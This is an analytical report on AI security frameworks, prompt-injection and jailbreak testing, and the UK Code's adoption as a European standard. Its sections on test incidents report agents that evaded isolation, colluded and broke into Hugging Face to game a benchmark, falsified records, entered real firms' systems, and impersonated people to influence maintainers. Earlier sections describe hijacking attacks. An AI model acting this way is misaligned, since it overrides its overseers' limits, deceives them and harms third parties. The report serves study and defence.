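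The incident record also has weaknesses. An entry in a vulnerability database usually describes a flaw found in a product, whether or not an attacker ever used it. A database of AI harms will naturally contain many wrong answers from AI systems, which may partly explain why Misinformation ranks so high. The project also knew how many incidents were recorded but not how many systems were in use, so it could not calculate how often any of these failures happens. OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications has a firmer basis because its data covers a known number of applications, more than 2.8 million, so analysts can work out what share had a given flaw.

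Patel says the vote and the record differ because the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the record shows what has already caused harm. Both are useful, but their weighted average is neither the probability of an attack nor the expected loss from one, and a company should not treat it as either.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that Excessive Agency belongs so high on the list, because a system needs some freedom to act if it is to find and repair its own faults. He also fears that companies will respond to the list by making their agents go through too many approval steps. He argues that an agent never behaves quite the same way twice, so nobody can approve all its behaviour in advance, and that detecting failures quickly would do more good. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, disagrees in the same article. He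 argues that a developer can limit exactly which records a model can reach, even though nobody can guarantee what it will do with hostile input.

Hayes's argument is stronger for the email assistant, which can summarise messages without permission to send them. Maccherone's is stronger for an agent whose job is to change things, such as one that repairs software, because it needs the dangerous permission to do that job. Neither argument settles whether Excessive Agency should rank third or sixth.

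The project leads put less emphasis on the order than on advice that runs through all ten entries: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They advise developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, Constantin (2026) reports that Wilson's practical recommendations include read-only tools, requests that carry only the user's own permissions, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. She adds that Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, and advises readers to keep both roles in mind.

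The 2026 document also contains a diagram that suggests a different way to set priorities. Eric describes three rings, with entry points on the outside, weaknesses that make an attack worse in the middle, and the final damage at the centre. Attackers work inwards, while defenders start with the damage they most need to prevent and work outwards, so the right first step depends on the product. Eric also read the recommended defences for all ten risks and found that six of the risks share the same few measures: minimal permissions, authorisation checks outside the model, and checks at the point where other software uses the output. A team that took those measures would make progress on much of the list, regardless of how the risks are ranked.

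### The list for AI agents

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications appeared in December 2025. OWASP draws the boundary between the two lists at the point where a model stops being a component of an application and becomes an actor, with tools, a memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems. The ten agentic risks are:

1. Agent Goal Hijack: an attacker replaces the agent's task with another.
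2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
3. Identity and Privilege Abuse: an attacker exploits the accounts and permissions that the agent holds.
4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a tool, add-on or other outside component is faulty or hostile.
5. Unexpected Code Execution: the agent runs code that nobody meant it to run.
6. Memory and Context Poisoning: hostile material stays in the agent's memory and affects later work.
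7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: an attacker forges or alters messages between agents.
8. Cascading Failures: one error spreads through connected agents and systems.
9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: people accept a harmful action because they trust the agent.
10. Rogue Agents: an agent acts outside its assigned role.

In practice, the LLM and agentic lists overlap. An email assistant that can send messages falls under the agentic list, but its main weakness is Excessive Agency, which is third on the LLM list. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a vendor's guide, explains that each agentic entry refers back to related LLM entries, and that Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency recur throughout. OWASP advises reading both lists.

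The OpenClaw cases that MITRE investigated came less than two months after the agentic list was published, and they fit it well. The poisoned add-on falls under the fourth risk, and the instructions left in the agent's later prompts fall under the sixth. This counts a little in the list's favour, although categories this broad would cover most attacks on an agent.

The method behind this list is less clear than that of the 2026 LLM list. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) reports more than a year of research, review and refinement, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. It calls the guidance "data-driven" but does not describe a set of incidents, a vote or a formula, so the order of the ten risks is best read as the contributors' judgement.

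According to the same announcement, an expert review board "further evaluated" the list, and the board includes representatives from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The OWASP GenAI Security Project calls the list "globally peer-reviewed" on the list's official page, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025). Neither text mentions a board vote on the list or approval by any of the three institutions.

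Experts from those institutions can review a document without committing their employers to it. NIST has its own procedure for committing itself to a document, under which its editorial board approved the taxonomy of attacks described at the start. The taxonomy's lead author, Apostol Vassilev, called the agentic list "technically sound" in a comment that OWASP published with his NIST job title. He is well qualified to judge the list, but OWASP did not claim that NIST had approved it or that the Commission had endorsed it.

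### The Cloud Security Alliance and CoSAI

Other industry groups address many of the same risks without ranking them. MAESTRO, published by the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, is a method for working out how someone might attack a system of AI agents. It divides the system into seven layers, including the model, the data, the software that runs the agents and the wider environment in which agents interact. The user looks for threats within each layer and for attacks that cross between layers. This takes more work than using a ready-made list, but the results apply to the user's own product. Ken Huang, who devised MAESTRO, also contributed to OWASP's agentic list.

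CoSAI, the industry coalition, publishes papers and tools on particular problems, including AI supply chain security and agent design. These cover a problem in more detail than a Top 10 entry can, but a newcomer would have to know which problem to look up.

The first version of the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, also from 2025, had 243 control objectives in 18 areas, far more than a small team could adopt at once. The Alliance's "Labs" website also carries research notes on AI security, but these lack the standing of the Matrix or MAESTRO because, according to an attached notice, AI helped to produce them and the Alliance has not officially reviewed them. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by a company that sells security testing, reports that an appendix to the new edition of OWASP's list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including the Matrix and ATLAS, and gives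 the version of each. A team that starts with Excessive Agency can use the appendix to find the Alliance's controls for it and MITRE's descriptions of the attacks.

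## Who designs and runs the security tests?

ATLAS and the OWASP lists describe attacks, but finding out how likely an attack is to succeed against a particular product takes a test. Government institutes in the US and Britain extended AgentDojo, the ETH Zurich test for AI agents. The company Gray Swan runs public hacking contests with both institutes, and the nonprofit consortium MLCommons grades chatbots. AI developers also test their own models or use outside firms. In 2026, several of these private tests went wrong when the models broke into real companies' systems.

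### The parts of a security test

A tester starts with a threat model, which sets out who the attacker is and what the attacker can reach. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from a Gray Swan contest that is similar to the email assistant example. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the assistant is supposed to summarise the mail. The attacker, who controls only the text of one marketing email, tries to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

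The tester also decides what the attacker knows. Gray Swan's contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. A stranger writing to a company's staff would know much less and might have to spy extensively first.

The attacker's budget can be measured in tries, time or money. Contestants could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four models by how much money an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack.

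The scoring rule can change the result as much as the attack does. In AgentDojo, a program checks the state of the simulated workplace after the agent has finished, for example to see whether an email was sent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this avoids relying on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong. Gray Swan also used a program to look for the harmful action, but in most scenarios a language model then judged whether the agent's reply to the user revealed the attack. If it did, the attack counted as a failure.

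The second check lowered the published rates substantially. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attacks passed the check on the reply, so its published rate is 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a published rate of 0.5%, but the paper's other figures imply that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant to a company that would be harmed by stolen data whether or not an employee noticed the theft.

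### What an attack success rate means

An attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. Gray Swan's contestants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%, but dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high risk if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that a single try fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all of k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

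1 − (1 − p)^k

With a success rate of 2% per try, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The table shows the results for that rate and for the lowest and highest rates in the contest.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker who can email a company at almost no cost could easily make 200 tries. But the formula assumes that tries are independent and have the same chance of success, which is rarely true of real attacks, so it can be badly wrong. CAISI repeated attacks 25 times for each of five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one try to 80% over 25. For independent tries at 57% each, the formula gives 98.5% after five tries and near certainty after 25.

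The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed in difficulty. Some attacks worked almost every time, while others hardly ever worked, and repeating an attack that hardly ever works adds little. Suppose that attacks succeed on 4% of tries against half of a product's weak points and never succeed against the other half. The average success rate is still 2%, but the chance of success over 50 tries at a randomly chosen weak point is about 44%, well below the 64% the formula gives. Using the average rate in the formula overstates the chance of success whenever the rate varies between targets.

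Tries can also depend on each other in other ways, which can raise or lower the chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on later tries, while a defender who notices the early tries can block the rest. A tester can also set a model to choose its most probable output every time, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) did in a study of 13 models. With that setting, an exact repeat of an attack will usually give the same result. A useful report would therefore give the success rate for each task and for several numbers of tries, and state what the attacker could change between tries.

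### AgentDojo and the US government's tests

The first version of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases, and later versions have more than 900. The cases cover four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. AgentDojo also checks that an agent can complete the malicious task when a user asks for it directly. Otherwise, an agent might appear secure only because it lacked the ability to carry out the attack.

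Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that their attacks were relatively simple. In January 2025 the US institute now called CAISI showed that new attacks could succeed far more often. Its staff tested an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing AgentDojo attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

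Both measurements used the same model and type of task, and only the attack changed. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacks as well as the model, and a low rate may only mean that the attacks are old or weak. The new attacks, which the red teamers wrote for the office setting, also worked in the other three, so a real attacker might not need detailed knowledge of the target. These figures are out of date and don't measure the security of any current model.

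CAISI also repaired faults in AgentDojo's cases and added more dangerous malicious tasks. These tried to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, or send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI's attacks often succeeded at all three. It warned against relying on the average success rate, because sending one harmless email to a stranger counts as much in the average as stealing a large amount of data.

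The code then passed from one government to another. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the public record of the US version, describes that version as an extension of the ETH Zurich code that can run through Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. Inspect gives a model each task, scores the result and keeps a log. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, includes AgentDojo with the US additions. Anyone can install the collection, so a company can run the same cases as a government institute. This makes results easier to compare, but the attacks still need updating.

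*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also used AgentDojo's tasks, but had human contestants write the attacks. The contest covered 10 models and five defences. Contestants scored only if the agent completed both the user's task and the malicious one, although the main results count success on the malicious task alone. Dziemian and colleagues cite this work as evidence that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it even when its designers had reported an attack success rate of zero.

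### The Gray Swan competition

In the contest mentioned earlier, Gray Swan, CAISI and UK AISI tried to keep the attacks up to date by paying people to invent them. The contest ran for three weeks, offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 participants, who attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios an agent used tools such as a shop's or a hospital's software, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking because Gray Swan had replaced the names.

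Contestants broke every model at least once, but their success rates varied 17-fold. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, followed by the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents using tools were hijacked in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a computer and 2.5% for those writing code.

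Opus 4.5 looks less secure when results are counted by scenario. Contestants found at least one successful attack on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) in Gray Swan's final results, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer who needs to know whether a patient attacker can find a way in should look at both measures.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared the models' attack rates with their scores on a science test and found only a weak link, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but quite different attack rates. How each company trains its models seems to matter more.

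After the contest, Gray Swan took 2,679 successful attacks and tried each one on all the models. The attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Contestants had also found one text that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Because a strong attack against one company's model is a danger to the others, Gray Swan published only 95 attacks, all on the Qwen model and none effective against any closed commercial model. It gave the full data to UK AISI and CAISI, and gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open ones. Outsiders can run the scenarios but cannot check the complete results.

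Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack, because contestants knew more than most real attackers would. "Upper bound" is too strong, because a contest finds only the attacks its participants think of in the time available. CAISI's earlier jump from 11% to 81% shows how much a better attack can change a rate. The contest also excluded attacks that develop over several exchanges.

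Gray Swan asked companies to turn off the filters many of them put around their models, and it ran 10 of the 13 models without the step-by-step reasoning that some can do before answering. When it later ran Kimi K2 both ways on the collected attacks, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without. The attack success rates therefore compare models rather than finished products. A product with filters, narrow permissions and approval steps could do considerably better.

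Gray Swan built the scenarios and wrote the paper. Anthropic, whose models performed best, proposed the competition, and both government institutes commented on the scoring. Gray Swan planned to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and models. By August 2026 it had held further rounds in the first quarter and in April, June, July and August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer that takes part in the contests. Newer models may do much better than the first 13. When Gray Swan tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro after the contest, 16% of the collected attacks succeeded, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

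### MLCommons and jailbreaks

MLCommons measures another weakness, the jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. A jailbreak doesn't require a third party or a hidden email. MLCommons takes its description from a forthcoming update of ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms, according to which jailbreaks "cannot be completely prevented". A benchmark can therefore measure how often jailbreaks work, but it cannot certify that a chatbot is immune to them.

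MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives each of 39 systems two grades on a scale from Poor to Excellent, one for its answers to plainly worded harmful requests and one for its answers when the same kinds of request come with a jailbreak technique. MLCommons calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". Under attack, 29 systems dropped by one grade, six dropped by two, and four kept the same grade. No system scored above Good under attack.

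Elsewhere MLCommons states that none of the 39 systems had a jailbreak score that matched its safety rating. Both claims can be true if the four systems' scores fell slightly but stayed within the same grade. Readers also need to see the grade under attack, because the gap alone can mislead when a system starts at Poor and has no lower grade to fall to.

MLCommons withheld the names of the systems, so the results show that the problem is common but don't help anyone choose a product. *AILuminate Security*, the white paper (Goel, Parrish and colleagues), has authors from more than 30 organisations, so the method has broad support but must satisfy many parties. In June 2026 MLCommons still labelled version 0.5 a draft release.

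Cisco (2026) objects that well-known safety benchmarks, including the one MLCommons built this test on, try each request in a single exchange and so understate what a persistent attacker can do. It recommends that companies publish success rates for each type of attack with every new model. Cisco sells AI security products and runs a rival leaderboard, so it stands to gain from this criticism, but CAISI's results from repeated attacks support the point about persistence.

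### NIST's draft guidance

Testers can count attempts and judge success in many ways, so they need common rules for reporting. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of such rules, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software can run and score without a person judging each answer. The draft has a glossary and three parts, which cover choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and companies that use AI.

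The guidance will be voluntary. CAISI accepted comments on the draft until 31 March. One of them, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), presents findings on the reliability of AI agents, which may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. In June 2026, CAISI's page still offered only the initial public draft.

Contests and red-teaming exercises, in which people keep inventing attacks, have revealed the most about hijacking but have the least official guidance. NIST AI 800-2 covers tests like AgentDojo but not these exercises, which need different rules. CAISI expects to write guidelines for further types of evaluation. Singapore AISI (2026) published a best-practice document in July that also leaves out red teaming. It covers little of what is specific to testing agents and refers readers to the NIST draft for that.

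Other NIST work addresses particular weaknesses of benchmarks. Another publication, AI 800-3, describes a statistical method for quantifying the uncertainty in a model's score, which NIST tried on 22 models and three general benchmarks. In July 2026, NIST began a programme for testing models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST has also outlined a more general document on AI testing, which it wants to align with ISO/IEC standards.

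### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

All this guidance concerns whether a test gives a sound result. In July 2026, a test at OpenAI did serious damage outside the company. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many got around both restrictions, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

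METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual runs. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack.

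The test itself was part of the cause. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. The benchmark's developers had not intended this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages.

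OpenAI and METR give slightly different explanations for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempts to look up solutions, while METR judged they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Both say many agents could already produce the right answers by cheating but believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' results.

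METR's evidence has limits. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the data, and about 7% of the records they assessed contained small passages that an agent had falsified. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where noted. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the work.

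OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. One of its teams saw some of the forbidden communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. After repairs, OpenAI resumed the tests. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 10 and 13 July, and OpenAI discovered it only after its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

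### Irregular's tests of Meta and Google models

The failures at Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, had a simpler cause. In a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026), Meta's spokesperson said a mistake in Irregular's set-up gave a model, Muse Spark, internet access during a test. Muse Spark then exploited a security flaw at another company. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) in August. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular denied that the models had escaped from a contained environment or done anything sophisticated.

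In Google's case, a small oversight added to the mistake. In a May 2026 test, its Gemini model had the task of getting information out of an invented company, but a real company shared the invented one's name. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the model guessed a password and entered the real company's service. It entered two other companies' systems using publicly available login details it had found. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* adds that, according to Google, the model stopped in all three cases and did no harm, and that Irregular has since changed its testing process.

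Similar incidents at Irregular involved models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A shared supplier can help developers get comparable results, but it can also repeat the same error across the industry. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular notified all four developers in late July. The developers informed the public separately, and Google was the last to do so, in September.

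UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in a cyber test and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. ComplexDiscovery reports that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious episode, a model invented identities and tried to influence maintainers of real open-source software. The institute found no resulting harm and no escape from the test environment.

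| Tests | Internet access | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Forbidden | Agents defeated the restrictions and attacked Hugging Face |
| Irregular, with models from four developers | Open by mistake | Models treated real companies as part of the exercise |
| UK AISI | Open on purpose | Agents took actions outside their instructions |

Stronger containment would help in the first case, but it would not have corrected Irregular's set-up or made it clearer to UK AISI's agents what they were allowed to do. A standard for these tests would have to require that someone independent of the set-up checks the network before a run, that the names of fictional targets don't match real ones, and that a person can stop the run when an alarm goes off. It should also require either a check that each task can be solved or a way for an agent to give up without penalty. AgentDojo's trial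 of each malicious task shows that such a check is practical for simple tasks. The check is much harder for a newly found software flaw, because the purpose of the test may be to find out whether anyone can exploit the flaw.

Testers also face a conflict between measurement and safety. OpenAI ran its agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities. UK AISI and Gray Swan turned off filters for similar reasons. Keeping every safeguard on would make a test safer, but the test might not show what a model could do for someone who had removed them. The more safeguards testers turn off, the more they depend on containment and on someone watching the run.

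METR wants AI companies to track such incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR was able to investigate at OpenAI because the company agreed. For the Irregular incidents, the public has had to rely mainly on statements from the developers and Irregular.

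## How did a British code of practice become a European standard?

The UK government published its Code of Practice on 31 January 2025. Just over ten months later, ETSI adopted almost the same provisions as a European Standard, after a vote by national standards bodies. The standard cites OWASP more than any other source, but OWASP's influence is clearer in the guide to following the Code, because a leader of its LLM list wrote that guide. Meeting the standard gives a company no presumption of conformity under the EU's AI Act.

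| Date | Document | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for secure AI system development | Joint advice from British and American cyber agencies, with the backing of agencies from 18 countries |
| May 2024 | Draft Code | Separate duties for developers, operators and those who control data |
| 31 January 2025 | UK Code and implementation guide | A final government text, still voluntary, with worked examples |
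| April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223 | Publication by an international technical committee |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI EN 304 223 | Approval by national standards bodies, which then have to adopt it |

### From guidelines to a code

The 2023 guidelines came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) based a draft code on them and published it in the *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*. The draft named the organisations mainly responsible for each principle and separated requirements from recommendations. In his foreword, the minister noted that 47% of organisations using AI had no specific security practices for it.

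Officials considered stronger measures but decided not to consult on binding rules until they had more evidence and international agreement. They thought industry should lead any certification scheme. They also dropped the idea of a form for developers to tell customers how they had secured a product, citing the burden on companies and possible legal liability.

Britain published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer devices in 2018 and later based legally binding security requirements on it. For AI, the government promised only to keep regulation under consideration.

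The consultation closed on 9 August 2024, a month later than planned, and DSIT missed its target of sending the Code to ETSI that September. The NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a slide presentation, reports 12 workshops and 123 responses, with 80% of respondents supporting the government's approach and 11% opposing it. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures don't measure opinion across the industry. Many asked for more help in applying the Code, and according to the UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, some doubted that the market had enough people with the right skills.

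DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, and rewrote many provisions. The final UK government text is looser than the draft in some places and stricter in others:

- The draft required companies to review their security training material at least every six months. The Code requires them to do so "regularly".
- The draft recommended red teaming or other adversarial testing. The Code recommends independent security testers but doesn't mention red teaming.
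- The draft required developers to list attackers' possible motives and routes. The Code has no such requirement.
- The draft required developers to check that public training data would not undermine their security. The Code requires them to record where the data came from, because they will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all.
- The Code turned a recommendation to log a system's inputs and outputs into a requirement to log system and user actions.
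- The Code added the requirement that systems withstand adversarial attacks.

The change on training data is sensible, since a developer can record where the data came from but can rarely prove that a huge dataset is clean. The loss of red teaming is harder to justify. CAISI's tests of AgentDojo, which showed how much new attacks can reveal, came out after the consultation closed but in the same month as the Code.

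### From a British text to a European one

DSIT (2025) announced that it would submit the Code to ETSI's Securing AI committee. ETSI completed Technical Specification TS 104 223 on 15 April 2025, 74 days after the UK published the Code. The committee's chair, Cadzow, said in *Polish presidency AI workshop* that the specification was based on the British consultation. The UK government gave up sole control of the wording by going to ETSI, which has more than 900 members from over 60 countries, including companies, governments and research institutions (ETSI, 2026).

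A technical specification doesn't oblige national standards bodies to do anything. To turn this one into a European Standard, ETSI used a procedure in which national standards bodies gather comments in their own countries and then vote, as the DSIT official Issy Hall describes in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*. Britain's body, BSI, takes part although the UK has left the EU. The procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard on the last day. Slovenia's standards body, for example, took comments on the draft until 30 November and published the finished standard on 6 January 2026.

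The vote gave the document wider formal support and a place in national collections of standards, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. The content changed little. The April specification had 72 provisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, and the European Standard also has 72. They match the British Code almost word for word, and most differences are cross-references or small changes of wording, such as "can" for "may". ETSI also added notes on how the Code's categories of developer and operator relate to roles in the AI Act. The standard's definition of end-users still contains a reference to "the voluntary Code", left over from the British text, without explaining which code that is.

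The main formal change was to the references. ETSI's April specification had listed 21 outside documents as normative, meaning necessary for applying the specification, including documents from OWASP, MITRE and several vendors. On a literal reading, a hospital securing a chatbot would have needed the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities in its own models.

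Listing the documents as normative was probably a drafting error. The specification described them as signposts to related work, and the provisions it shares with the Code contain no instruction to follow them. In December, ETSI moved all 21 to the informative list. The OWASP and MITRE documents therefore had normative status in the baseline for about eight months, which probably made little practical difference.

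### The thirteen principles

ETSI groups the principles into five phases of an AI system's life. In the table, "required" means a provision contains at least one "shall". The last two columns list the OWASP, MITRE and vendor documents that ETSI cites under each principle in the European Standard.

| Phase | Principle, shortened | Provisions | Required | Nonprofit sources | Vendor sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
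| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 5 | 4 | OWASP, ATLAS | Google, Cisco |
| Design | 2. Design for security | 9 | 8 | OWASP, ATLAS | Cisco, OpenAI |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 7 | 5 | OWASP, ATLAS | Google, Nvidia |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 5 | 1 | OWASP, ATLAS | – |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 7 | 6 | OWASP | Cisco, Amazon, Nvidia |
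| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 6 | 5 | OWASP, ATLAS | – |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 6 | OWASP | – |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 6 | 3 | OWASP | Cisco |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 6 | 2 | OWASP | Google, Nvidia |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates | 4 | 2 | – | – |
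| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | 4 | 1 | OWASP | Cisco, Amazon, Nvidia |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 2 | – | – |

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a requirement and 23 contain only recommendations. ETSI is strict about the supply chain but much less so about testing, monitoring and human oversight. For example, an operator must keep logs but is only advised to analyse them.

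The provision on threat modelling (identifying possible attacks on a system) has the same division. Developers and operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". The next sentence recommends that the analysis cover AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data). A company could therefore argue that it had met the requirement without considering any of these three attacks.

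The standard's introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but none of its 72 provisions does. The rules on minimal permissions and disclosure would still help with the email assistant. Under the disclosure rule, if the model's developer knows it cannot stop hidden instructions from working, it must tell the company operating the assistant, and that company must tell the staff who use it.

Cadzow said in ETSI's announcement that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design. The standard is worded more cautiously, stating that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even with controls, and the red-teaming results support that wording.

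### OWASP's part in the implementation guide

Respondents had asked for practical help, so DSIT commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that accompanies the Code, lists him as a senior security architect at the IT company Kainos and co-lead of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gave technical comments. The government submitted the guide to ETSI as the basis for Technical Report TR 104 128, which explains how to apply the standard but is not binding on anyone who claims to meet that standard.

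In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos applies the provisions to four kinds of project:

- an organisation that builds a chatbot on another company's model
- a software company that trains an existing model further to detect fraud
- a large developer that sells access to its own model
- a small organisation that builds a specialised model and releases it openly

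These examples help because the right measures depend on who controls the model. The chatbot's operator can limit what the software around the model does but usually cannot inspect the training data. Sotiropoulos offers his solutions as examples, and companies can meet the provisions in other ways. He also makes the Code's vague "regularly" a little clearer by explaining that it can mean continuous, daily or weekly action where the risk is high, and quarterly or annual action where it is lower.

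The guide uses OWASP's vocabulary. Sotiropoulos defines Excessive Agency, an entry on the LLM list, and includes it among the most common threats. The Code and the European Standard don't use the term, although they require developers to manage the risks of unnecessary functions. Sotiropoulos lists three OWASP projects as references and directs readers who want a complete catalogue of attacks to the OWASP AI Exchange, ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy.

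This is commissioned authorship, the second of the five forms of government adoption described at the start. It gave someone from OWASP a say in how thousands of potential readers understand the Code, though officials could still accept or reject his wording. He also works at Kainos, so the guide is not purely nonprofit work. The published documents don't separate what he contributed in each role.

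### What the citation count measures

The European Standard's principles contain 73 citations. Ten are to the OWASP AI Exchange, more than to any other source, and five are to ATLAS. Another 15 are to the five vendors: five to Cisco, four to Nvidia, three to Google, two to Amazon and one to OpenAI. Another seven are to a framework that IBM wrote with the World Economic Forum. Public bodies account for 34, almost half of the total.

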